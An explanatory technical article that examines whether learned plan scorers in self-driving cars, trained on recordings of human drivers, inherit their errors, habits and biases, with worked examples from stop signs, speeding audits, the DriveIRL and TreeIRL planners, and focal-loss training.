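# Whether a plan scorer trained on human drivers inherits their errors and biases

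## The question and the parts of a driving planner

A self-driving car's planner is the software that decides, many times a minute, where the car will go over the next few seconds. In one common design, the planner first generates a set of candidates, which are possible paths, each with its own speeds. A learned module called the scorer then gives each candidate a number, and the car follows the candidate with the highest number. Developers often train the scorer on recordings of people driving. People make mistakes at the wheel and routinely bend traffic rules, which raises the question of whether a scorer that learns from them picks up the same faults.

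### Two candidates at a stop sign

Suppose such a car is approaching an all-way stop on a quiet street, with nobody else at the junction. One of its candidate plans stops at the line, waits a second and pulls away. Another slows to about 5 mph and rolls through. Which of the two would a scorer trained on human drivers rate higher, and why?

Rolling through a required stop is illegal. In Nevada, where some of the planners discussed later drove on public roads, Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 484A.255* (2019) defines a required stop as "complete cessation from movement", and the definition remains in the statutes' *Chapter 484A* (2026).

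Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports a claim by Ashok Elluswamy, then head of Tesla's Autopilot software, that only 0.5 percent of people stop at stop signs. Elluswamy was citing Tesla's own data during a live stream, and the figure must depend heavily on the speed below which a car counts as stopped. If it is even roughly right, though, recordings of ordinary drivers show many cars rolling through stop signs and very few stopping. The car in the live stream ran software that Tesla had trained on video from its customers' cars, and at one junction it slowed for the sign but drove over the painted marker without stopping. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the company had trained the system specially to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. This is an anecdote about one drive, and Kothari does not mention candidate plans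 or a scorer, but it shows why the stop sign is a good place to start.

Tesla had met the same behaviour earlier in a quite different form. An October 2020 release of its driver-assistance software contained a "rolling stop" function that engineers had written on purpose. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, lists the seven conditions under which the car would pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph:

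- the driver had enabled the function;
- the junction was an all-way stop;
- the car was already below 5.6 mph;
- there were no relevant moving cars nearby;
- there were no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby;
- visibility was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla knew of no collisions caused by the function, but according to the report, entering such a junction without a complete stop may increase the risk of one. The company switched the function off by software update in some 54,000 cars, which it could do because the behaviour was a rule that somebody could read and delete. A scorer that has learned to roll through these junctions has no such rule, because the behaviour is spread across the scores it gives candidate plans. The only way to find it is to look at which plans the scorer ranks first.

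Explaining why a scorer favors a path is harder than finding which path it favors. A high score for rolling through the stop sign could reflect drivers' real preference for saving a few seconds when they see little danger at an empty junction. It could also reflect a routine they follow without weighing anything, or the scorer may only have learned that recorded paths near stop signs tend to have this shape. All three explanations give the same ranking at the empty junction, but their rankings can differ when the scene changes. If a tall hedge hides the cross street, a scorer that had learned the preference should score the roll lower, while one that had learned only the shape would have no basis for doing so unless the recordings happened to include hedged junctions where drivers stopped.

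### From sensors to steering

The ranking is one of several steps, and any of them can introduce or remove a fault. In the first step, perception, software turns camera images and, on many cars, laser distance measurements into a description of the scene: the lanes, the signs, and the positions and speeds of other road users. If perception misses the stop sign and no stored map contains it, the scorer has no basis for ranking a plan that stops above one that doesn't.

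The planner then generates candidate plans. The planner in *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which runs on production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, generates 32 candidates, each a string of 60 points covering six seconds. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses 64 candidates of eight positions each, half a second apart. Both planners generate candidates with a neural network, while others use hand-written formulas or search through possible manoeuvres. Whatever the method, the scorer can only rank the candidates it gets, so if none of them comes to a full stop, the car will not stop, however much the scorer improves.

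The scorer then gives each candidate a score. Current planners work this way, as older ones did. For example, *SparseDriveV2* (2026) selects the candidate with the highest aggregated score. Planners differ in what the score represents. In DriveIRL (*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) and its successor TreeIRL (*TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), it represents how closely a candidate matches what a skilled human would do. *SparseDriveV2* combines closeness to the human path with marks from a rule-based program for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules.

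Many planners add checks before or after the scorer. A safety filter is a hand-written check that removes candidates before they reach the scorer. Waymo, which runs driverless cars, uses a separate onboard layer to verify paths after its learned model has produced them, as the company explained in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), that layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. At the stop sign, either kind of check could block the rolling stop even if the scorer would rank it first, provided the check covers stop signs. A filter that checks only for collisions would allow the rolling stop at an empty junction.

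Last, a controller turns the winning candidate into steering, throttle and brake commands. The planner of Ren and colleagues replans ten times a second, so the car drives only the first stretch of each six-second plan before a new one replaces it. A four- or five-second approach to a stop sign therefore contains forty or fifty selections. A planner could rank the full stop first in most of them and still roll through the sign because it switched to the roll in the last half second. This makes a ranking from a single moment weak evidence of what the car will do.

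### Why developers learn the scorer

A demonstration is a recorded stretch of human driving that developers use as a training example. A reward is a number for how good an outcome or a path is, and a cost is its negative. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the standard form, in which the total for a path $\tau$ is the sum of the rewards along it:

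$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the car's action in that situation, $s_{t+1}$ is the next situation, and $T$ is the number of situations in the path. A scorer usually assigns one number to the whole candidate rather than to each step, so its output corresponds to $G$.

Writing $R$ by hand is difficult because each fix adds another number that somebody has to choose. In a simple version for the stop sign, the developer subtracts one point for every second of travel and $p$ points for crossing the line without stopping. If a full stop takes three seconds longer, rolling through scores higher whenever $p$ is below 3. Setting $p$ to 100 fixes this, but a car that notices a half-hidden sign late will then brake as hard as it can, even with a lorry close behind. To prevent that, the reward also needs a term for being hit from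 the rear, with its own weight.

Real driving has many more such terms. Knox and colleagues count progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. The people with a stake in the result range from passengers to nearby residents, and driving culture differs by region. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds weather and the type of road. Knox and colleagues found no established method for showing that one reward function serves these people better than another. Most of the value of a trip becomes clear only at its end, so designers are tempted to add hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for changing lanes. These hints can have unintended effects. The lane-change penalty, for example, also discourages moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox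 and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications they surveyed used such hints. Developers of working cars also complain that tuning by hand is slow, and Phan-Minh and colleagues note that improving the car in one area often makes it worse in another.

With demonstrations, the developer doesn't have to choose $p$, because the recordings determine it. Human faults can therefore get in: if most of the recorded drivers roll, the learned equivalent of $p$ may be low even though nobody chose to make it low.

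Imitation learning, one of two broad ways of learning from demonstrations, copies what the driver did. In its simplest form, a network receives the scene and produces the driver's path or pedal movements. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, describes an imitation-learning network whose behaviours "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Somebody has to decide which driving counts as high quality, and that decision matters as much as the copying.

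Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, using an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, finding by trial and error behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. If a driver rolled through a stop sign, for example, IRL looks for weights on time, law and risk that would make rolling a sensible choice. The inferred reward might carry over to scenes that no driver recorded, where there is nothing to copy. But the inference is only as good as its assumption, and a driver who rolled without thinking was not acting on any weights. In practice, IRL can also overlap with imitation, since a scorer described as IRL can still learn by picking out the candidate nearest to the human path.

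### Lapse, habit, bias and missing experience

"Human error" covers several things that ought to behave differently in training.

A lapse is an occasional error that the same driver usually avoids. For example, she glances at the navigation screen, notices a stop sign late and stops with half the car over the line. Ren and colleagues deal with a similar error. Their data come from moments when a driver supervising the automated car took over, and these drivers often acted too late or took over when the car's plan had been reasonable. Supervising a car and guessing what it will do next differs somewhat from ordinary driving, but in both cases the recording shows a correction that starts too late. A model that copies such a recording may learn to respond late.

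A habit is a risky or unlawful practice that most drivers follow in a given situation. Rolling through the empty junction is a habit if Elluswamy's figure is roughly right. Driving above the limit along with everyone else is another, though whether it is a fault is debatable. Tesla asks regulators for an exemption so that its system can exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases, to drive at what the company calls the appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic. The request can be defended on safety grounds, since a car much slower than those around it is also a hazard, but it would still let a machine break the posted limit because people do.

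A bias is a systematic skew in judgement or in how drivers treat different road users. For example, drivers at the stop sign might wait for an approaching car but roll in front of a cyclist who is just as close. Each roll looks like any other, so the skew can be found only by comparing many recordings of approaching cars with many of approaching cyclists.

Lapses are scattered, so a large body of recordings should average them out, at least where drivers do not all slip in the same place. More recordings of the same kind will not remove a habit, because most drivers share it. They will not remove a bias either, and may even make it easier to learn, because a larger sample gives a clearer pattern.

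Missing experience is a different problem, though it is easy to confuse with these. The scorer fails because the recordings contain too few dangerous scenes, even though the recorded people may have driven well. For example, a careful driver may go years without meeting a car on a cross street that runs its stop sign at 40 mph. Tomov and colleagues say training data under-represent events such as aggressive cut-ins and jaywalkers, and Waymo mentions a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway.

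Even in ordinary scenes, a recording contains only the path the driver took, as Rao and colleagues point out, so it doesn't show how good or bad the alternatives were. Recordings of good drivers contain little bad driving, so a scorer's training data may include no path that clips the kerb. Rao and colleagues therefore also train their scorer on computer-generated alternatives, including failed ones. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) does something similar by shifting the recorded path sideways and lengthwise in graded steps.

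The two kinds of failure can look identical from outside. Suppose a car rolls through a stop sign and hits a crossing vehicle. Its scorer may have learned to favor rolling through stop signs, or its training data may have lacked cross traffic that fails to stop, and quite possibly both are true. The remedies differ because adding simulated near-misses does not remove a preference for rolling at empty junctions, and removing every roll from the recordings does not teach a scorer about drivers who ignore the sign.

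### What the evidence has to settle

Showing that a planner has inherited a human fault requires tracing the fault through each stage, from the recorded driving to the planner's behavior. The first step is to check whether the fault is in the data. For the stop sign, that means knowing how fast the recorded cars were moving as they crossed the line. The recorded drivers may not be typical, since some companies record trained staff and others record customers. The next step is to check whether the scorer learns the fault in training. A fault that is common in the recordings can still have little effect on the scorer, for instance if the training procedure discards unsafe examples or if the scorer's inputs do not include stop signs.

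The planner may not act on the scorer's preference. A check may remove a rolling stop that scored highest, or the scorer may favour a full stop that the generator never offered. The usual tests may also fail to reveal an inherited error. If a test rewards closeness to what a human driver did in the same scene, and that driver rolled, a car that stops loses marks.

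## What recordings of human driving contain

A planner can inherit a fault only if the recorded drivers commit it often enough for it to appear in the data. Speeding is the best-measured fault. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* reports that in 2024, 43 percent of car drivers broke the limit on 30 mph roads and 44 percent did so on motorways, but only 9 percent did on single-carriageway roads under the national speed limit. *Speed limit compliance increases in 2024* (Road Safety GB, 2025) explains that the government takes these measurements where traffic flows freely, such as on roads without junctions, sharp bends or speed cameras. Recordings of ordinary trips, which include queues and red lights, should therefore contain less speeding.

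Most drivers who speed exceed the limit by a small amount. Department for Transport figures for 2022 show that half of all cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads, but only 5 percent exceeded it by more than 10 mph. Training data from such drivers would contain many examples of driving at 33 mph and few at 45 mph.

American figures look similar, though they come from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. Waymo (2023) used its own cars to measure the speeds of nearby vehicles in San Francisco and Phoenix over ten days. It found that vehicles were speeding as much as 47 percent of the time, some by more than 25 mph. On roads with limits of 25 and 30 mph, they were speeding 33 percent of the time, as Axios reported in *Waymo's monitoring your driving speed in San Francisco* (2023).

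### Checking the recordings against traffic rules

Roadside surveys cover the public, while a scorer learns from a particular dataset. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, checked one directly. They took the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 103,354 twenty-second recordings from six US cities, and scored every tracked vehicle once a second against two rules. For speed, the score is

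$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{limit}}{v}\right)$$

where $v$ is the vehicle's speed. A car at or below the limit scores 1, and a car doing 40 in a 30 zone scores 0.75. They left out vehicles travelling at less than 80 percent of the limit, since a car stuck in a jam has no chance to speed. The average was 0.967. More than 60 percent of the results showed no speeding at all, and scores below 0.75 were rare. (The paper equates 0.75 with driving 25 percent over the limit, but by its own formula the excess is a third.)

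The second rule was the American advice to stay three seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Bogdoll and colleagues projected each vehicle forward for three seconds at constant speed and looked for another vehicle in the way. If there was one, the score was the actual distance divided by the three-second distance, so a car following at 1.5 seconds scored 0.5. Drivers broke this rule more often and by more than the first. The average score was 0.867. Over half of the vehicles kept the rule strictly, but that share includes vehicles with nobody in front, which also scored 1, so it must be lower among cars that were following another. The lowest scores came partly from perception errors, in which the dataset shows two vehicles overlapping. A scorer trained on those scenes would receive a few false examples of one car driving through another.

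How common short gaps appear to be depends heavily on the rule used to define them. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translated German traffic law into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time, and checked drivers in INTERACTION, a public dataset of dense traffic. Its rule for following requires enough room to stop safely if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes, with one second allowed for reaction. Drivers broke this rule about 8 percent of the time at a German merge and about 4 percent at a Chinese highway merge. An earlier check by other researchers left out the reaction time and found far fewer violations.

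Suppose a car follows 15 metres behind another, both travelling at 10 m/s (about 22 mph). The time gap is 1.5 seconds, half of what the three-second rule requires. But if both cars can brake equally hard, the follower needs only the 10 metres it covers while its driver reacts, so it satisfies the braking rule with 5 metres to spare. An audit using the three-second rule would count this driver as a clear offender, while one using the braking rule would count the same driver as careful.

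Lane changes broke the German rules more often. In both countries, roughly one in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. Where two lanes merge into one and cars should alternate, only about 1 percent of vehicles in the German data and a little over 2 percent in the Chinese data went out of turn. Compliance varies so much from rule to rule that a general statement about whether drivers obey the law would not help a developer decide what to look for.

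### Stop signs and pedestrians

There is much less evidence on incomplete stops. Elluswamy's figure of 0.5 percent comes from a remark on a live stream, and neither audit covered stop signs. On any dataset whose map marks stop lines, it would be simple to find each car's lowest speed just before the line. This check would need more frequent measurements than Bogdoll and colleagues used, because a car can stop for half a second between measurements taken a second apart. It would also need a tolerance for tracking noise, since a stationary car may appear to creep.

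Researchers have run field experiments on whether drivers treat Black and White pedestrians differently. In a study in Portland, Oregon, published in 2015 by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, trained Black and White men, dressed alike, approached the same crosswalk in the same way. About twice as many cars passed the Black men before one yielded, and they waited about a third longer. In 2017, Coughenour and colleagues published an experiment with one Black and one White woman at two crosswalks in Las Vegas, with less uniform results. In the higher-income neighbourhood, more cars drove through while the Black woman was in the road than while the White woman was, but drivers there were also less likely to stop for the White woman waiting at the kerb than drivers in the poorer neighbourhood were. Both experiments were small, and differences between the volunteers other than race could have affected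 the results.

If recorded drivers share this bias, whether a scorer can learn it depends on how the planner represents pedestrians. The DriveIRL planner of Phan-Minh and colleagues represents each road user by type, bounding box and speed. Its scorer cannot distinguish a Black pedestrian from a White one standing in the same place, so the bias could at most make it slightly less likely to yield to all pedestrians. A planner that works directly from camera images could learn the bias even if nobody labelled race, because the difference is visible in the images and the recorded drivers' behaviour would vary with it.

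### Whose driving developers record

DriveIRL and TreeIRL learned from people driving test cars for Motional, the company that developed both systems. For DriveIRL, Phan-Minh and colleagues describe "a skilled human driving our vehicle". Tomov and colleagues trained TreeIRL's scorer on 1,360 hours of what they call human expert driving. Neither description covers how Motional chose the drivers, what instructions it gave them or whether anyone reviewed their driving before it became training data.

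Still, the setting makes some faults less likely than others. Someone who drives a company car for a living, and knows that its sensors record everything, probably doesn't text at the wheel or do 50 in a 30 zone. The same person may well follow closely in a queue or drive slightly above the limit to keep up with traffic, since few drivers consider either a mistake. Professional operators should therefore have fewer lapses than the public but many of the same habits. They may also have habits of their own, such as unusual caution around anything that could end up in an incident report.

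Recordings from customers' cars, which Tesla uses, contain whatever the public does, including the speeding in the roadside figures and presumably the rolling stops. Their advantage is volume. A large fleet meets rare situations that a few test cars never will, and it records enough driving that a developer can keep only some of it. The selection criteria then affect which habits remain in the training data. Tesla's phrase "high quality and safe driving" could describe a filter that removes rolling stops or one that keeps them because they are smooth and uneventful.

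Some developers can also train on the vehicles around the recording car, which mostly have ordinary drivers but are seen from outside and sometimes half hidden. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, chose to use only the recording car's own path, as "typically the highest-quality trajectory". "Quality" here may refer to the measurement as much as the driving, because a car can measure its own position far more accurately than it can estimate another vehicle's. The audit by Bogdoll and colleagues covers all tracked vehicles, so it is only a rough guide to what a model trained on the recording car alone learns.

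Developers select scenes as well as drivers, usually for reasons unrelated to driving faults. Most frames in a driving log show a car keeping its lane at a nearly constant speed, as *RedLight-VLA* (2026) points out. Developers discard or down-weight these frames because they teach a model little about difficult situations. Any such selection changes how often each fault appears in training, and few developers report by how much.

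### The DriveIRL recordings

Phan-Minh and colleagues describe their data in unusual detail. The set contains 182,032 scenes from the centre of Las Vegas, each with one second of past driving and ten seconds of what the driver did next, about 556 hours in all. They wanted the planner to learn to follow other cars well, so they removed scenes in which the driver changed lanes or strayed far from the lane. They then tagged the remainder automatically, and a scene can have several tags:

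| Tag | Condition | Share of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | heading changes by less than about 6 degrees | 89.6% |
| Stopped | the car does not move during the scene | 29.4% |
| Intersection | the car passes through a junction | 15.5% |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | the car moves to within 10 m of a stationary one ahead | 8.4% |
| Close | time gap under 1.7 s | 6.2% |

The car went faster than 9.64 m/s in only 33,646 scenes, or 18 percent, although the speed limit on the Strip, the city's main hotel street, is 15 m/s (about 34 mph). Speeding must therefore be much rarer here than in the roadside surveys, because the traffic seldom allowed it. A scorer trained on these scenes could show no bias toward speeding on the Strip and still have learned nothing about how to drive on an open road at night.

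Removing the lane changes kept both good and bad examples out of the data used to train DriveIRL's scorer. If Las Vegas drivers are like those at the German and Chinese merges, many of the removed lane changes left too little room for the car behind.

The remaining tag, close following, applies to 11,232 scenes. It is a poor guide to danger, so the 6.2 percent should not be read as a measure of bad driving. A car moving at 2 m/s, 3 metres behind the car in front, has a time gap of 1.5 seconds, so the scene counts as close following. Yet if the car ahead stopped dead, a driver who took a full second to react and then braked at a moderate 3.5 m/s² would need only about 2.6 metres to stop. At 15 m/s, the same time gap is 22.5 metres, but the same driver would need about 47 metres. At that speed the driver relies on the car ahead also taking time to stop, which it usually does, but not if it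 hits something.

The tag also doesn't record who created the gap. Other cars often cut in on the Strip, and a driver who has just lost half of her following distance that way has made no error unless she fails to restore it. She may not be able to restore a full three seconds, because at the speed limit that is a gap of 45 metres, and another car may move into it. The time gap also leaves out relative speed, so it doesn't distinguish a driver who holds a steady 1.5 seconds from one who passes through 1.5 seconds while closing fast on a stopped taxi.

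By another measure in the same paper, these drivers never tailgated. In the tests, Phan-Minh and colleagues counted tailgating only when the car came within 1.5 metres of the one ahead, a threshold they derived partly from watching their expert drivers. Deciding which of the 11,232 scenes show a fault would require checking speed, closing speed, how long the gap lasted and how it arose. Phan-Minh and colleagues had no reason to do this, because they regarded close scenes as rare and important rather than suspect. In one experiment they duplicated such scenes until the scenes made up 10 percent of the training set. If some of the scenes show poor driving, duplicating them multiplies the bad examples along with the good ones.

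### What the recordings leave out

Recordings of human driving contain almost no crashes. Even if the DriveIRL car had driven all 556 hours at the Strip's speed limit, it would have covered less than 19,000 miles, and most people drive many times that far between collisions. The test scenes contain no front collision by the human driver. Near misses must be more common, but no tag marks them, and a near miss that the driver handled well looks much like ordinary firm braking.

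Because the recordings contain no crashes, risky habits look harmless in them. Drivers keep these habits because they nearly always end well. If a thousand drivers roll through a stop sign and nobody hits them, the recordings contain a thousand examples in which rolling saved three seconds and did no harm, but not the rare collision that would justify the full stop.

Recordings also omit the driver's reasons. A recorded path that ends at a stop line does not show whether the driver stopped for the red light or for the car in front. *RedLight-VLA* therefore adds separate training signals for the state of the light and the stop line.

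A related problem is that training treats the next few seconds of recorded driving as a plan made at the start, when the driver was reacting to events as they unfolded. If a light turns green in the fourth second, the recording shows a car that waits and then pulls away, which the driver could not have planned at the start. To reduce this problem, Tomov and colleagues gave less weight to the later part of each recorded path. Without a correction like this, a scorer might learn that setting off towards a red light is reasonable, because the light so often changed in the recordings.

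### When the driver and the sensors see different things

A driver may slow down because she hears a horn, but if the car has no microphone, the recording shows braking with no apparent cause. It is more worrying when the sensors detect something the driver missed. For example, a driver may pass much too close to a cyclist hidden in her blind spot. If the car's sensors detected the cyclist, her mistake appears in the training data as a preference, as if she knew the cyclist was there and chose to pass at half a metre.

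Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) studied this difference in perception, known as the imitation gap, in *IGDrivSim*. They first used a maze in which the demonstrator could always see the goal and walked straight to it, while the learner saw only its immediate surroundings. The learner needed to explore first, but it never learned to because none of the demonstrations included exploration. Imitation worked when the demonstrator and learner had the same view, whether full or restricted.

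They then used Waymax, a driving simulator that replays scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They kept 152,808 of the 487,002 training scenes, choosing those in which the car's path crossed someone else's and leaving out those in which the car was nearly stationary. They trained networks to copy the human driver's movements under six conditions, one with everything in the recording and five with restricted or corrupted perception. For each condition, they also trained a second version that combined imitation with reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for every moment the car was in a collision or off the road. The results below are percentages of test scenes, averaged over three training runs.

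| What the learner perceived | Collision, imitation only | Collision, with penalties | Off road, imitation only | Off road, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.24 | 21.17 | 7.78 | 6.69 |
| Own position blurred (3 m standard deviation) | 22.26 | 20.94 | 8.73 | 7.25 |
| Each vehicle hidden 70% of the time | 23.00 | 21.70 | 7.96 | 6.85 |
| Only a circle of 6 m radius | 23.47 | 22.73 | 5.73 | 4.49 |
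| Only a circle of 4 m radius | 24.30 | 24.25 | 7.18 | 4.28 |
| Only a 120-degree cone of 4 m radius | 25.16 | 24.65 | 8.34 | 7.00 |

Grislain and colleagues conclude that the imitation gap hinders safe driving and that penalties mitigate it. Their results support the claim about penalties well, since the penalties lowered nearly every figure, but the evidence that the gap hinders safe driving is weaker. Under pure imitation, a practically blind car that could see no further than four metres had a collision rate only two or three points worse than a car with the full recording, and a car with a six-metre view left the road less often than one with the full view. The penalties also helped the full-view learner about as much as most of the others, which suggests that they supplied experience of collisions, which imitation lacks however much the learner can see. A network that collides in a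 fifth of scenes with complete information has problems beyond perception, even allowing for the other vehicles following their recorded paths and being unable to avoid it.

The maze therefore demonstrates the gap more clearly, and the driving results are better evidence for adding penalties than for the size of the problem on the road. In the simulator, the learners trained with penalties braked hard when an obstacle entered their small field of view, whereas the human drivers had seen it coming and slowed gently. A scorer trained on those gentle stops is likely to rank hard braking low, even in fog, when the car detects the obstacle late and hard braking is the only candidate that avoids it.

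## How a scorer learns from recordings and picks a plan

DriveIRL and TreeIRL learn from recordings in almost the same way. For each recorded scene, the software generates candidate plans, marks the one nearest to the human driver's path as the right answer, and adjusts the scorer so that this candidate scores higher than the rest. On the road, the car has no human path to compare with and follows whichever candidate scores highest. Some of these steps can add faults that no recorded driver committed.

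### Candidates and features

The 2022 version of DriveIRL usually generates 50 to 150 candidates, which all follow the planned route and differ mainly in speed. Each has one constant acceleration, ranging from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and a short curve that returns the car to the lane centre if it has drifted. No single candidate can therefore slow down and then speed up again. The car could still roll through a stop sign, but only by switching from a braking candidate to an accelerating one before it stops. TreeIRL builds its candidates by tree search in half-second steps, and the braking can change at every step, so one candidate can contain a whole rolling stop.

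The DriveIRL scorer does not receive the scene itself. Phan-Minh and colleagues give it six features of each candidate:

- the time until the candidate would hit another road user, capped at four seconds;
- the car's speed, the distance to any road user close ahead, that road user's speed and the difference between the two speeds;
- the largest jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes and which passengers feel as a jolt;
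- the largest sideways acceleration;
- the candidate's path joined to the car's actual motion over the past second;
- the car's speed relative to the speed limit.

A small neural network with about 88,700 adjustable parameters turns each feature $i$ into a number $y_i$ between −1 and 1, taking the other features into account. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights $w_i$ that the network also learns:

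$$r(\tau) = \sum_i w_i\, y_i(\tau)$$

Each $y_i$ cannot fall below −1, so the collision feature can lower the total by only a limited amount. The formula doesn't guarantee that this penalty will outweigh the score for a smooth ride at the right speed, so the scorer has to learn the balance from the training data. Interaction between the features also matters. When Phan-Minh and colleagues prevented it, the rate of front collisions in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.018.

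TreeIRL's scorer gets more information. Tomov and colleagues first train a network to predict how other road users will move, then freeze it and use its internal description of the scene, including the map, as an input to the scorer. This makes the scorer more flexible but also makes it harder to tell which facts about a scene can affect a score.

### The candidate that counts as right

A human path almost never matches a candidate exactly, so DriveIRL treats the candidate whose points are closest to the human's on average as the one the human chose. The match is usually good, with an average gap of about 0.3 metres over six seconds on a measure that also penalises differences in heading.

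Small differences between a candidate and the human's path can still matter in traffic. Suppose a driver brakes gently, then harder, and stops two metres behind a taxi. A candidate that brakes at a constant rate may match this path well on average but end inside the taxi. If the software marks that candidate as the right answer, the scorer learns from a plan that would have hit the taxi. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore removed possibly unsafe candidates before looking for the nearest one. They also tested a version without this step and one that used the human's own path as the right answer. Each version drove in 1,000 simulated scenes, with the other vehicles repeating their recorded movements.

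| Right answer in training | Front collisions | Tailgating | Comfort (1 is best) | Distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest candidate after removing unsafe ones | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.840 | 2.290 |
| Nearest candidate, possibly unsafe | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.823 | 2.518 |
| The human's own path | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.553 | 2.870 |

If the collision rate counts each scene once, keeping the unsafe candidates raised the number of scenes with a collision from 1 to 36. The increase is mostly due to labelling, so it doesn't prove that unsafe human driving produces an unsafe planner. Tomov and colleagues describe the excluded candidates as those that collide with the recorded movements of other road users. The human driver did not collide with those road users, so any such candidate misrepresents what the driver did. The last column also supports this explanation, because the planner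 ended up further from the human paths, and faithfully copying bad driving should have brought it closer.

Human faults may still have contributed. "Possibly unsafe" could cover more than collisions, and a stricter check would also have removed some candidates that correctly matched a driver who was following too closely. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Phan-Minh and colleagues explain the poor result with the human's own path by noting that real paths do not come from the same distribution as the generated candidates and are not available on the road. A scorer trained this way can probably do well in training by recognising marks of a real recording, such as slightly uneven acceleration, that no generated candidate has, without learning much about why drivers chose their paths. Those marks don't help it rank the candidates, and learning them may make its rankings worse,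 given how far comfort fell.

Tailgating in these experiments seems to have come from the planner rather than from the human drivers. During training, Phan-Minh and colleagues randomly shift the car's starting position, typically by about a metre along the lane, so that the scorer learns to correct small errors. Without these shifts, tailgating rose from 0.015 to 0.055. The drivers never tailgated by this measure, so the planner cannot simply have copied them. More likely, small errors carried it too close to the car ahead, and it had not learned how to recover.

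TreeIRL instead measures closeness by comparing speeds as well as positions. It weights speed differences five times as heavily and later points exponentially less. Four seconds before the line at a stop sign, drivers who will roll through and drivers who will stop are braking in much the same way. Their paths differ mostly in the later points, which carry little weight, so the scorer has to use scenes recorded close to the line to learn whether to stop. In those scenes, the emphasis on speed can also distort the label. If a driver crosses the line at 2 m/s and the only candidates nearby are a full stop and a roll at 3 m/s, the faster roll is nearer in speed and may be labeled the right answer.

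### From scores to a loss

Both planners convert scores into probabilities with the maximum-entropy model, which assumes that a driver chooses each path with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Over a finite set of candidates $\mathcal{T}$, this gives the function known as softmax:

$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{\exp r(\tau^*)}{\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} \exp r(\tau)}$$

Here $\tau^*$ is the candidate marked as right. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training determines only the differences between candidates' scores. No score threshold separates acceptable candidates from unacceptable ones. If every candidate runs the stop sign, one of them still ranks first, and its score may not look unusual.

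The loss is a number that training tries to make small. The plain version, called negative log-likelihood, is $-\ln P(\tau^*)$, which is near zero when the scorer gave the right answer a high probability and grows as that probability falls. DriveIRL and TreeIRL use a modified version called focal loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\left(1 - P(\tau^*)\right)^{\gamma} \ln P(\tau^*)$$

The extra factor shrinks the loss on examples the scorer already predicts well. The focusing parameter $\gamma$ controls how much the loss shrinks, and Phan-Minh and colleagues set it to 2.

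Three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the candidate's probability. The two right-hand columns show the loss if the human took that candidate.

| Score | Probability | Plain loss | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.41 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.090 | 2.41 | 1.99 |

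Under the plain loss, the surprising choice costs about 6 times as much as the expected one. Under focal loss, it costs about 44 times as much. What changes the scorer, however, is the slope of the loss, meaning how hard one example pushes up the score of the right answer. With $P$ short for $P(\tau^*)$, the push is $1 - P$ for the plain loss and

$$(1-P)^{\gamma+1} - \gamma P (1-P)^{\gamma} \ln P$$

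for focal loss. For the expected choice, the push falls from 0.33 to 0.10. For the surprising one it rises from 0.91 to 1.11, so the surprising example now pushes about 11 times as hard as the expected one, compared with 2.7 times under the plain loss.

Phan-Minh and colleagues adopted focal loss because straight, uneventful driving dominates their recordings. It brought the planner closer to the human drivers in rarer scenes. The average distance from the human path fell from 5.76 to 4.50 in right turns and from 3.52 to 3.33 in scenes with close following. The front collision rate fell from 0.004 to 0.001, but that is a difference of about three collisions in 1,000 scenes, too few to show much. Duplicating rare scenes in the training set had a similar effect, but using both methods led to slightly more tailgating than focal loss alone.

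The formula doesn't account for why an example is surprising. The driver who took the third candidate may have braked late because she was looking at her phone, or she may have braked early because she saw a child behind a parked van. In either case the loss is 1.99, and training adjusts the scorer just as strongly.

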